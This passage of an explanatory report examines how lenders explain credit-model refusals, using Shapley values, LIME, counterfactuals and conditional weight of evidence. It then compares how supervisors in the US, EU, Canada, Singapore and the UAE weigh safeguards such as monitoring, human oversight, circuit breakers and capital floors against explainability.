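The same rule resolves how to divide the lost points in the altered scorecard, where a missed payment took off more points at high utilisation. Utilisation took off 45 or 85 points depending on the order, so its share is the average, 65. The missed payment took off 80 or 40, so its share is 60. Adding 12 for income gives a total of 137 points.

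Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies a short list of conditions. The shares must add up to the gap, an input that never affects the score must get nothing, and two inputs with identical effects must get equal shares. If two models are added together, each input's shares must add up too. These are sensible conditions for dividing money between partners. They do not establish that a refused applicant needs a division at all, and other correct figures are available for the same refusal:

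| Question | High utilisation | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| What is its share of the 90-point gap? | −45 | −45 |
| What would it do to the reference applicant's score on its own? | −10 | −10 |
| What would the applicant score without it? | 640, approved | 640, approved |

The last row matters most to an applicant whose utilisation figure is wrong, and the Shapley share could mislead her. If the pass mark were 620, she might add the 45-point share to her score of 560 and conclude that correcting the figure wouldn't help, when it would raise her score to 640.

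Zest AI rejects the technique of dropping one input at a time and recording the change, because it cannot account for interactions. The technique does fail as a way to divide the gap, since it assigns 80 points to each factor, for a total of 160. But 80 points is what the applicant would gain by correcting either one. The technique misses the penalty described earlier that applies when either of two factors is bad.

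*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, calculates how much computing the decomposition requires. A model with n inputs needs 2ⁿ scores, one for each composite record. For 20 inputs, that is about a million scores, far fewer than the 2.4 billion billion possible orders of the inputs, because different orders pass through the same composites. The researchers consider 20 inputs manageable and would merge related inputs if there were more.

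SHAP is a family of programs that calculate or estimate these shares. For boosted trees, some versions use the structure of the trees to get exact answers quickly. Versions also differ in what they substitute for the applicant's own values. Some use a single reference applicant, some average over many, and others use values typical of people who resemble her in the inputs already switched. The last method can give an input a share merely because it is correlated with others, even if the model ignores it. This would be a problem for an American lender, whose notice may name only factors it actually considered or scored.

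Integrated Gradients is a related method often used for neural networks. It moves in small steps along a straight line from the reference applicant's values to the applicant's, measures how steeply the score changes with each input at every step, and multiplies each input's average slope by the total change in that input. The results again add up to the gap between the two applicants' scores.

### LIME

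LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one applicant. It creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record and has the model score each one. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to those scores, giving the copies most like the original the greatest influence, and presents the weights in that sum as the explanation.

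LIME's explanation depends on how wide a neighbourhood the program uses. In the example, suppose it uses only the applicant's record and the two records that differ from it in one factor. The scores are 560, 640 and 640, and a formula that takes off 80 points for each factor fits them perfectly, but it predicts 720 for the reference applicant, who scores 650. If LIME gives all four records equal influence, the formula takes off 45 points for each factor, as Shapley does, but is wrong by 17.5 points on all four scores.

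Nair and colleagues conclude that LIME will not work for a refusal when the applicant and the reference are far apart and no straight-line formula fits between them. Rudin's objection also applies to LIME, because its formula is a simplified local copy of the model. A Shapley calculation uses the model's own scores throughout, and Zest AI relies on this difference when it says its methods are not approximations. That claim is true of exact calculations, but programs that sample only some of the composites estimate the shares.

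### Counterfactual search

To give a counterfactual explanation, the lender looks for the smallest change to the applicant's record that would have led to approval and reports it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that this may suit ordinary customers better than a technical account. They give the example of a mortgage that the bank would have approved if the customer's average debt had been 15% lower.

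The lender first has to decide which inputs may change and how to compare changes in different units. The applicant in the opening scorecard has 538 points and needs 620. She can't undo the missed payment, so she must gain 82 points from income and utilisation. She could earn 41 thousand more, or she could pay off her cards completely, which gains 75 points, and earn 3.5 thousand more. The raise alone is the smaller change if the lender treats a thousand of income as equivalent to one percentage point of utilisation (41 units against 53.5), but the second option is smaller if a thousand is equivalent to two percentage points (57 against 82). Either option would bring her to 620, but most people would find only one of them useful.

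Software can automate the search. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool that lets a user ask a series of questions about a decision, including which case is closest to it but has a different outcome. If the rule requires an income of "more than 50 thousand", there is no smallest qualifying income, so the user sets a small margin above the threshold. For a neural network, the tool searches a simpler stand-in model, so a lender would have to run the suggested change through the real model before telling the customer about it.

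Nair and colleagues see two difficulties with using the nearest approvable record as the reference. The line between approval and refusal is estimated from data, and each applicant gets a different reference, which may be hard to explain to customers. The uncertainty of the line seems less serious when explaining a past decision, since the lender applied that line however uncertain it was. But it does matter to an applicant who spends a year following the advice, because the lender may have replaced the model by then.

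They also object to models whose scores jump, as those of boosted trees do. If a tree splits at 45% utilisation, moving from 45.1% to 44.9% might turn a refusal into an approval. The counterfactual would be accurate, but a lender would struggle to justify the difference in outcome. Many traditional scorecards have the same fault, because they sort incomes or balances into bands.

### What firms say they use

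Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that firms in the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA most often used SHAP and feature importance, which ranks inputs by their influence on a model. They add that banks surveyed by the European Banking Authority in 2023 mentioned counterfactuals among their measures.

FinRegLab reports a shift towards Shapley methods among American lenders. Lenders with boosted trees often use a version of SHAP designed for trees, while those with neural networks tend to use Integrated Gradients. Some have begun to use Owen values, a variant of Shapley's rule that handles related inputs as groups. Other lenders restrict their models enough to read the reasons more or less directly.

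Opinion on LIME is divided. Zest AI does not use it, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors names it, along with Shapley values, as a tool that could accompany a complex model, provided the insurer recognises its limits.

### Choosing the reference applicant

Every Shapley figure depends on the reference applicant, as the leading reason did in the opening scorecard. In an example from the insurance supervisors' guidance, a customer learns that driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Unless she knows whose premium the insurer compared with hers, she cannot tell what these are percentages of.

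Lenders make this choice in several ways. FinRegLab says that many SHAP programs compare an applicant with a random sample from the data used to build the model, and that many lenders override this and use approved applicants. Some lenders instead measure how far the applicant's points for each factor fall below the maximum, so that they needn't revise the comparison when the pass mark changes. Suppose the opening scorecard stopped adding points for income at 100 thousand. The applicant would then be 132 points below the maximum for income, 75 for utilisation and 40 for the missed payment. Under this method, many people with ordinary incomes would be told that income was their main problem.

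A distant reference has a similar effect in the demonstration by Nair and colleagues, which uses simulated credit-card data. The lender refuses anyone with a predicted chance of default above 25%. One refused applicant has a chance of 29.4%, and the reference applicant has 1.6%. The method works in log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default. On that scale the gap between the two applicants is 3.24, but the refused applicant missed approval by only 0.22. About 93% of the gap that the method divided was therefore the difference between a borderline applicant and an excellent one.

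That supports the preference for a reference close to the pass mark, but the lender must still choose which applicants near the mark to use. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and trained a boosted model that refused the riskiest 20%. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen either at random or by similarity to the applicant. They measured similarity by how often the model's trees sorted the two records into the same final branch. Switching between the two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants.

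Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, which the researchers knew because they had written it, changed the leading reason for only about 7%. In this simulation the choice of comparison group mattered far more than errors in the model. One applicant, whom they selected because the change was unusually large, shows how it happens (the contributions are in log odds):

| | Applicant | 50 random near-passers | 50 similar near-passers |
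|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 53% | 53% on average | 27% on average |
| Any account 30 or more days late | Yes | 54% of them | All of them |
| Oldest account, in months | 294 | 81 on average | 181 on average |
| Contribution of late payments | | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of card borrowing | | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Contribution of age of credit history | | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap, all factors | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

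When the applicant is compared with the random group, card borrowing slightly favours them, so a notice would not mention it. The notice would name late payments and the age of the applicant's credit history, which is more than 24 years old. The second reason correctly reflects the simulated formula, in which a long history adds risk at high utilisation, though it sounds absurd. Late payments contribute more than the whole gap because other factors partly offset them.

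The similar group probably gives more useful advice, since it shows what separated her from people who also had late payments but still got credit. The random group puts more emphasis on the late payments themselves, which she would want to check in case they weren't hers. A notice with several reasons could serve both purposes, but Shapley's formula doesn't specify which group the lender should use.

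### From scores to a notice

A model may use several inputs that measure much the same thing. FinRegLab gives an example with eight inputs, four of which count late payments on bank cards or store cards over the past 30 or 90 days. Those four have the largest Shapley values (0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15), and the other four have 0.1 each. A notice giving the top four reasons would list late card payments four times.

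Lenders therefore assign each input to a broader reason, add up the values within each reason, and list the largest totals. In the example, late card payments total 0.7, high utilisation 0.2, and high unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy 0.1 each. All four now fit on the notice. If the lender had kept late payments on bank cards and store cards separate, they would have taken two places with 0.35 each, and either the balances or the bankruptcy would have been left off.

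FinRegLab says that adding the values is valid because Shapley values keep their meaning when summed. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the sum generally differs from the value a group would get if the method treated it as a single input. Suppose a model takes off 90 points only when an applicant has a late bank-card payment, a late store-card payment and high utilisation all at once. If the lender calculates a value for each input separately, each gets 30 points, so the late payments total 60. If the lender groups the late payments before calculating, the group and utilisation get 45 each. If a bankruptcy takes off another 50 points, adding separate values puts late payments first on the notice, while grouping them beforehand puts the bankruptcy first.

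When inputs depend on each other, it seems better to group them before switching them. Utilisation is balance divided by credit limit, so switching only one of the three creates a composite record that nobody could have, and the model's score for it means little. Sudjianto and Burakov switch all three together. However, the result does not show which of the three to name in a notice, which has to be specific.

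The wording of a reason can also be false. Models often rate people who barely use their credit as riskier than those who use a moderate amount, so "credit usage too high" would be wrong for some applicants whose utilisation counted against them. The lender can name the factor without saying whether it was too high or too low, write separate reasons for the two cases, or constrain the model to always treat higher utilisation as worse. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) compared models with and without such constraints, using SHAP, Integrated Gradients and points below the maximum. It found that the explanations were sensible for the constrained models but nonsensical in every case for the unconstrained ones. But an odd explanation may accurately describe an odd model, in which case the constraint improves the explanation by improving the model.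 FinRegLab warns that a constraint can reduce accuracy where risk really is higher at both low and high values.

### Conditional weight of evidence

A Shapley value shows how a factor affected the score, but not how much the factor reveals about whether this applicant will repay. The latter is closer to the question of whether the refusal was justified.

Scorecard builders have long used a measure called weight of evidence: the logarithm of how common a characteristic is among people who defaulted relative to those who did not. Everyone with 85% utilisation gets the same value, whatever else is in their records. Sudjianto and Burakov propose a conditional version, which measures how much a characteristic changes the odds of default once the rest of the applicant's record is known:

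W = log[p ÷ (1 − p)] − log[q ÷ (1 − q)]

Here p is the chance of default given the whole record, and q is the chance given everything except the characteristic being explained. Suppose people who match this applicant on payment history, inquiries and everything else except card borrowing default 10% of the time, and including the applicant's card borrowing raises the figure to 20%. The odds of default rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, which is 2.25 times as high, and the natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81.

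Among refused applicants in the simulation, card borrowing contributed 0.42 to the score gap on average but supplied only 0.19 of conditional evidence, because late payments and inquiries already showed much of what it indicated about financial stress. For the applicant in the table, both card borrowing (1.05) and late payments (2.01) were strong evidence of risk. The measure may therefore be useful as a check, since the comparison with random near-passers would have left card borrowing off her notice.

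Conditional evidence, which measures what each item adds once the others are known, would be a poor way to choose the reasons. If a record contains the same missed payment twice, neither copy adds anything once the other is known, so both get zero and the notice would omit the missed payment. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore say that conditional evidence is not an adverse action reason.

A lender also has to estimate q. The most accurate method in the simulation trained a second model to predict the first model's probabilities from the rest of the record. Its typical error for card borrowing was 0.17, which was small enough to be useful because the true values varied between applicants by about 0.51. For instalment loans the error was 0.09, but the true values varied by only 0.10, so the estimates were of little use. The method also assumes that the first model is accurate.

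### Building a picture of the whole model

Banks can combine explanations of individual decisions to study a model's general behaviour. They calculate Shapley values for thousands of applicants and average them for each input, or count how often each reason comes first. FinRegLab says some lenders watch these counts after launch, because a sudden shift may mean the applicants or the model's performance has changed.

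Averages can hide effects that run in opposite directions. In the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, the age of the credit history contributed only −0.02 on average among refused applicants, but it was the leading reason for refusing 5% of them. Averaging the absolute contributions would show that the factor matters, but not which applicants it hurts.

Charts can have the same problem. A partial dependence plot shows the average score as one input changes and everything else stays as it is. For the altered scorecard, it would show only the average number of points lost for a missed payment. An individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate line for each applicant, would show that some lose 40 points and others 80.

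The overall breakdown of reasons also depends on which applicants are used for comparison. In the same simulation, card borrowing was the leading reason for 26% of refusals when the comparison group was random and 33% when it was similar to the applicant. A bank that switched from random to similar groups would attribute more refusals to card borrowing, even though its model and applicants had not changed.

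## The view that general understanding and safeguards can be enough

A supervisor who cannot rely on a bank's breakdown of the reasons for an output may put more trust in evidence of how often the model is wrong, how steadily it behaves and how quickly the bank could stop using it. On the third view, a bank that has this evidence and knows in general how its model behaves may sometimes do without a full explanation of each output. It uses compensating safeguards instead, which are controls that a supervisor accepts because an explanation is lacking.

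Pérez-Cruz and colleagues made a detailed case for this view in September 2025. They wrote for the supervisors who set model risk management rules, but their opinions are their own and do not bind those supervisors or the Bank for International Settlements.

### Why strict rules fall hardest on opaque models

Few of the rules that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed mention explainability, but many depend on it. Directors must understand a model well enough to question it. Developers must document its theory, assumptions and logic, and validators must judge whether its design is sound. Staff who use the results should be able to challenge the model's assumptions when an output makes no sense. A bank can do all of this for a scorecard. For a deep neural network, it can document the training but cannot explain how an applicant's data leads to her score in terms a director could dispute.

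The rules also require the bank to rate the risk of each model and examine the riskier ones more closely. Complexity raises the rating, and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority names lack of explainability as one source of complexity. Suppose a bank is choosing between a scorecard and a neural network for the same mortgages. The money and customers at stake are the same, but the network gets the higher rating, so the validators must examine its logic more closely even though they can read less of it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that, "somewhat ironically", the rules make explainability matter most for the models that lack it.

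An opaque model can contain more undetected mistakes, so it deserves closer scrutiny. But the bank may have no way to pass the examination, and a rule meant to adjust the amount of scrutiny then effectively bans the model.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a ban would deprive banks and insurers of tools that might improve risk management and customer service, and that financial stability could suffer as a result. If supervisors kept such models out of capital calculations, banks would also have less reason to develop them for their own risk management. The size of these losses depends on how much better the complex models are. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the Canadian supervisor OSFI and the Global Risk Institute doubt that complex models always predict better.

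### The proposed waiver

The European Banking Authority has the mildest response. It would have banks avoid unnecessary complexity, and developers would have to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones, including on highly unusual inputs.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues go further and would let a supervisor waive part of its explainability standard. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, and it could fall only a little short of the standard. The supervisor would also consider how risky the use is and require safeguards.

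The word "unambiguously" could exclude a good many models. Here are invented default rates for two models that each approve the same number of applicants:

| Test | Scorecard | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants like those in the training data | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Applicants from a past recession | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Applicants with under two years of credit history | 5.5% | 6.1% |

On 100,000 ordinary loans, the complex model would prevent 600 defaults. But it does worse on people with short credit histories, so the bank might ask for a waiver that covers only applicants with longer histories and keep the scorecard for everyone else.

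A small gap in explainability is harder to define. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues offer no way to measure the gap, and they say there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. For a lending model, a supervisor could count the refusals for which the bank can state a reason and confirm it by running the model again. A bank that could do this for 98% of its refusals would have a small gap by that measure, but if it refused 20,000 people a year, 400 of them would still have no confirmed reason.

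### The safeguards and the failures they address

To test a model for arbitrary outputs, a tester gives it the same case several times, or a set of nearly identical cases, and checks whether the results agree. Exact repeats are useful mainly for language models, which choose their words partly at random. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan applicant in 5% of runs and approving her in the rest. Twenty runs have a 64% chance of revealing the disagreement (1 − 0.95²⁰), and sixty runs have a 95% chance.

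A boosted-tree model gives the same score every time it receives the same data, so the tester has to alter the data slightly and look for jumps in the score. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could require frequent tests, including some by outsiders. However, a model can be consistently wrong, and it would refuse the applicant with the merged credit file on every run.

Output monitoring is for a model that worked well at first and then stopped suiting its customers or the economy. Defaults are the best evidence of this, but they can take a year or more to appear, so lenders also watch the scores. Many use the population stability index (PSI):

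PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Here e is the share of applicants who fell into a given band of scores when the lender built the model, a is the share who fall into it now, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum covers all the bands. Suppose the lender refuses everyone in the lowest band. The lowest, middle and top bands at first held 20%, 50% and 30% of applicants, and now hold 30%, 50% and 20%. The index is 0.10 × ln 1.5 + 0 + (−0.10) × ln 0.667, or about 0.08. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 requires no action, yet refusals have risen by half. A lender therefore needs to watch the refusal rate as well. It could not tell from either figure whether the applicants have become riskier or the model has developed a fault.

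Data governance deals with bad inputs. The bank checks where its data came from, whether the data are accurate and complete, and whether the people in the training data resemble its present customers. If it had required a credit file to match the applicant's date of birth and address as well as her name, it might have caught the merged file before the model used it. With a language model, a firm can also supply relevant documents with each question and confine the answer to them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that firms could disclose such adjustments. However, a model can still draw the wrong conclusion when its data are accurate.

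Human oversight is meant for cases that a model handles badly, often because they are unusual. Morrison Foerster describes two forms of it in its summary of the OCC's framework for examiners. A human in the loop reviews and approves each output before the bank uses it, while a human on the loop watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

Putting a human in the loop gets expensive. If a bank receives 2,000 applications a day and a proper review takes ten minutes, it needs about 42 reviewers working eight hours each. One person on the loop costs far less, but that person mostly sees charts and alerts, which would not show a single wrongful refusal. An opaque model also makes the reviewer's job harder, because someone who doesn't know why an applicant scored badly must either assess her file from the beginning or trust the score.

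An automatic halt, or circuit breaker, is for failures that happen too fast for a person to stop. Suppose a lender scores 200 applications an hour and normally refuses 20% of them, or 40. That number typically varies by about 6 by chance (the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 5.7). The lender might set the system to halt at 63 refusals in an hour, which would almost never happen by chance. If a broken data feed then reported every income as zero and the model refused everyone, the system would halt after 63 applications, or about 19 minutes.

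A fault that wrongly refused two extra people an hour would hardly ever trigger the halt, but it would affect 5,000 people over a year of 250 ten-hour days. Monthly monitoring is more likely to find it. In a 200-hour month, the lender expects 8,000 refusals, and chance typically changes that total by only about 80. An extra 400 would therefore be noticeable, unless the lender attributed them to weaker applicants.

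A bank that stops using a model needs something to replace it. For uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could require banks to be ready to drop a model as soon as they find a relevant flaw. A bank without a replacement may keep using a model it knows is faulty so that it can continue lending. Being ready probably means maintaining a simpler model, with current data and staff who know how to use it. The bank also needs good records of past decisions, because withdrawing the model doesn't help people it has already wrongly refused.

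Capital floors guard against a model that underestimates losses. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, and the amount depends on its risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Some banks calculate the weights with their own models, and Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, has used machine learning to do it. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, warned that a black box that a bank's staff do not understand well "does not provide confidence over the rating process".

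Under the committee's current standard, Basel III, a bank's own models cannot reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. For complex AI models, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter floor, or permission to use them only for certain kinds of risk and lending. Suppose a bank's standard figure is €4 billion, its AI model halves that, and the supervisor sets the stricter floor at 85%:

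| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formulas | €4.0 billion | €320 million |
| AI model, no floor | €2.0 billion | €160 million |
| AI model, 72.5% floor | €2.9 billion | €232 million |
| AI model, 85% floor | €3.4 billion | €272 million |

If the model has underestimated the risk, the extra €112 million that the 85% floor adds to the model's figure is available to absorb losses, even if nobody knows why the model was wrong. The floor also weakens the bank's incentive to build a good model, since using the model saves the bank €48 million instead of €160 million. The floor protects depositors and the financial system but does not help a refused applicant.

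### The insurance supervisors' exception

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) had accepted a similar exchange two months earlier. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) begins with a general rule that supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially where they may materially affect customers, the insurer's solvency or its compliance with the law. An insurer can follow the rule by using only simple systems, by using complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models, or by adding tools such as Shapley values.

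The exception is for highly complex systems, such as those that combine images, video, audio and text. The IAIS accepts that it may be impossible to explain these to the desired level, and says that insurers should then consider guardrails or human oversight and document what they adopt. A guardrail is a limit on what a system may do. Suppose a neural network estimates the cost of repairing a car from photographs. The insurer might let it pay claims of up to €2,000 on its own and send all the others to an assessor, including any that the network would reject. The network can then only approve claims, so any unfavourable decision comes from a person who can give the customer reasons.

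This exception is in one respect more generous than the waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose, because the complex system need not outperform a simpler one. An insurer that chooses to use video in its pricing has created the impossibility itself. The IAIS partly addresses this by adding that, where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations, an insurer "could instead consider alternative simpler models". This is mild advice, and IAIS application papers create no new requirements, so each national supervisor decides how firmly to apply it.

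The American Academy of Actuaries, commenting on a draft, supported the idea of alternative governance measures but stressed that both human oversight and guardrails are important. The final paper says guardrails "or" human oversight. The actuaries' version seems safer, because a limit on payments will not help someone whose claim an assessor wrongly rejects, and an assessor may not notice a slow rise in overpayments.

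The IAIS also wants systems to fail safely, or to pass the case to a person, in conditions where they are unreliable. Whether a failure is safe depends on who is at risk. A lending system that refuses everyone when its data feed breaks protects the bank's money but not the applicants, who would be better off if the system held their cases for a loan officer.

Some of the paper's examples do not clearly distinguish explaining an output from controlling it. The IAIS's list of ways to explain outcomes includes a customer service chatbot that tells a policyholder it is 85% confident that her policy covers the damage and offers to connect her to a human agent. That may well be a good safeguard, but the confidence figure doesn't explain why the chatbot gave that answer.

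### American guidance with no explainability standard to waive

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the OCC's 2021 handbook as an example of fitting explainability to the model's use. The handbook required a bank with a hard-to-evaluate model to decide whether the model was explainable enough for its purpose. The OCC dropped the handbook in April 2026, along with its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The guidance that US agencies issued in their place sets no required level of explainability, so American supervisors have little left to waive.

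The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies accept that, for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be a more practical way to show that the design is sound than an understanding of the model's theory. A bank might therefore defend a neural network by showing that it gives the same result as a well-understood scorecard for most applicants and predicts better where the two differ. A bank with an urgent business need may even use a model before it has finished validating it, provided that it considers controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. These safeguards then temporarily replace part of the general understanding on which this view relies.

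The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. If a bank considers a model immaterial because little business relies on it and its purpose is minor, the bank may only need to list the model and monitor whether it becomes material.

The framework that the OCC announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026) helps examiners judge each use of generative and agentic AI by the harm that a failure or misuse could cause. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. The April guidance does not count simple rule-based software as a model, so the same agent could fall outside that guidance but get close attention under the framework.

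Rating models by the consequences of their use removes some of the irony that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues complain about. A language model that drafts internal memos can get a low rating however opaque it is. A lending model can't get one as easily, because its consequences are serious and explainability is still one of the factors in the rating.

The OCC's framework leaves the choice between explanations and safeguards to the bank and the examiner's judgement. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts, and have not prescribed particular practices. In April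 the agencies said they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic kinds they had left out.

### Europe's high-risk class

The EU's AI Act also grades systems by their use, but legislators wrote the list of high-risk uses into the law. The list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness (unless it is used to detect fraud) and AI that assesses risk and sets prices in life and health insurance. Pricing for car or home insurance is not on the list.

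Under Article 13, the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, must make it "sufficiently transparent" for the bank or insurer to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, limits and known risks. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it.

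Article 26 covers the firm that uses the system. The firm must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and ensure any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious enough risk, and tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. Much of its existing model risk management will therefore count.

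These safeguards add to an explanation and do not replace one. Human oversight cannot make up for a lack of understanding, because Article 14 requires the overseers to understand the system. Article 13 leaves some room, since the instructions need to describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". A provider might therefore be able to sell a credit model that cannot explain each score, if the bank can interpret the scores and use them properly. The bank would still have to answer a refused applicant who asked for an explanation under Article 86 or another law.

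The Digital Omnibus amendment to the Act, in force since July 27, 2026, gave banks more time to prepare by postponing the duties for these uses to December 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued guidance in 2025 for insurers' uses outside the high-risk class. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list EIOPA among the authorities that are starting to expect more explainability for riskier uses.

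### Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

In Canada, OSFI's *Guideline E-23* will apply to banks and insurers from May 1, 2027. Mondaq notes that it does not prohibit any particular kind of model. In a 2023 draft, OSFI expected validators to make sure that the relevant people could understand a model. Firms commenting on the draft asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added some for every stage of a model's life. A Canadian bank may therefore choose an opaque model, but it has to address explainability from development onwards. Safeguards seem mostly to be required in addition to explainability. Because OSFI applies the guideline in proportion to a firm's size and risk, it could presumably accept a less detailed explanation where little is at stake.

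On October 7, 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines that cover all financial institutions and all AI, including the generative systems that the American guidance leaves out. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms may tailor their approach to their risks. According to Digital Policy Alert, the rules on oversight and risk management start in October 2027, and the controls over each system's life cycle start a year later. Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agentic AI.

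A strict duty to explain every output would have been hard to combine with such a broad scope. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that in 2024 MAS found few established methods for explaining what generative AI produces. An earlier set of MAS principles does give customers some protection, since firms should let them ask about decisions made with AI, appeal those decisions and request a review.

Countries differ most over models from outside vendors. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms in Singapore must answer for AI that other companies develop or run for them. Japan's Financial Services Agency concedes that a bank may have to validate a vendor's model using the best information it can get. By contrast, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that under the 2022 standards of the central bank of the United Arab Emirates,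 a bank that does not fully understand a vendor's model must not consider it fit for purpose, so monitoring cannot make up for the lack of understanding.

A strict reading of the Emirati rule would exclude nearly every licensed language model, since vendors seldom reveal what data they used for training. Oddly, the rule does not cover equally opaque models that banks build themselves. But it gives vendors a good reason to disclose more, since they cannot sell to banks that do not understand their products. It also reflects a bank's need to know something about how a model works to design safeguards for it. For example, a bank that knows nothing about the training data cannot tell when a new group of customers falls outside that data.

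| Rule or proposal | Can safeguards replace an explanation? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Yes, for a clearly better model with a small gap | Proposal to supervisors |
| IAIS paper | Yes, where the desired explainability is out of reach | Advice to supervisors |
| US guidance, April 2026 | It sets no explainability standard; other tests can stand in for theory | Not enforceable |
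| OCC framework, November 2026 | It leaves this to the bank and the examiner | For examiners only |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | No, they are additional | Binding from December 2027 |
| EIOPA guidance | Expected explainability varies with risk | For uses outside the high-risk class |
| Canada's E-23 | Mostly additional, in proportion to risk | From May 2027 |
| Singapore's guidelines | Firms fit their controls to their risks | In phases from October 2027 |
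| UAE standards | No, for a vendor's model | In place since 2022 |

### What a waiver cannot do for the customer

Better Markets, an American nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, thinks the OCC's AI framework neglects borrowers. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objects that the framework does not address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. It wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI.

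The framework does not change the lender's duty to give specific and accurate reasons, so refused applicants lose no rights. However, examiners may be slower to recognize that a bank's notices are poor if they have no explainability standard to apply.

The objection is stronger against a waiver. A supervisor can relax its own standards for model risk management, but the bank owes its reasons to the customer, and the supervisor cannot waive the customer's right to them. An American lender with a waiver would still break Regulation B if its notices were vague or false. Data protection and consumer credit law would still require a European lender to explain its decision.

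Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that existing guidelines on model risk contain little about a firm's responsibilities to its customers, and that opacity would make those responsibilities harder to meet. They also expect higher standards of explainability where a firm is likely to have to explain its decisions to outsiders. But they do not say what happens if a supervisor grants a waiver and a customer then asks for the reasons behind a decision about her.

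A waiver is therefore easiest to defend when nobody receives an adverse decision from the model. A bank might use an opaque model to forecast its cash needs, estimate the losses on a portfolio or pick out payments for staff to investigate. The bank's staff and its supervisor have the most need to understand such a model, and they can reasonably settle for evidence that it works and that the bank can stop it.

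When a lender refuses credit, most of the safeguards cannot replace reasons. Monitoring produces overall rates, and a halt stops the system, but the applicant cannot learn from either what to dispute. A human reviewer can give the applicant reasons, but they will be the true reasons for the refusal only if the reviewer actually made the decision.

Even so, a lender could hold a waiver and obey the law. The waiver would excuse it from explaining the model in full, but the notice must still give accurate reasons for the individual refusal. The lender may be able to confirm those reasons by running the model again. If it cannot confirm any reason, it should not use the model to refuse people, however good its safeguards are.

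Some lenders might try to avoid the problem by using the opaque model only to approve applications. That works for the photographs of damaged cars because an assessor decides afresh every claim the model does not approve. In lending, the opaque model would probably reassess applicants the scorecard had refused and approve some of them. If an applicant fails both, the opaque model's result is part of the reason she was refused. When a loan officer reviews a borderline score and refuses the loan, American lenders must already draw their reasons from both stages, and by analogy this lender would have to draw its reasons from both models.

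The IAIS's suggestion of using a complex model to fine-tune a traditional one is more promising. Suppose the lender's opaque model, which makes no decisions itself, shows that a missed payment is a much worse sign in people with high credit utilisation. The lender can test that pattern on past loans and, if it holds up, deduct 80 points instead of 40 for a missed payment in those cases. The lender gains some of the complex model's accuracy, and every refusal still comes from a formula it can read. If it refuses an applicant because she has both a missed payment and high utilisation, it can name that combination in her notice.

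## Are the reasons given for credit-model decisions accurate?

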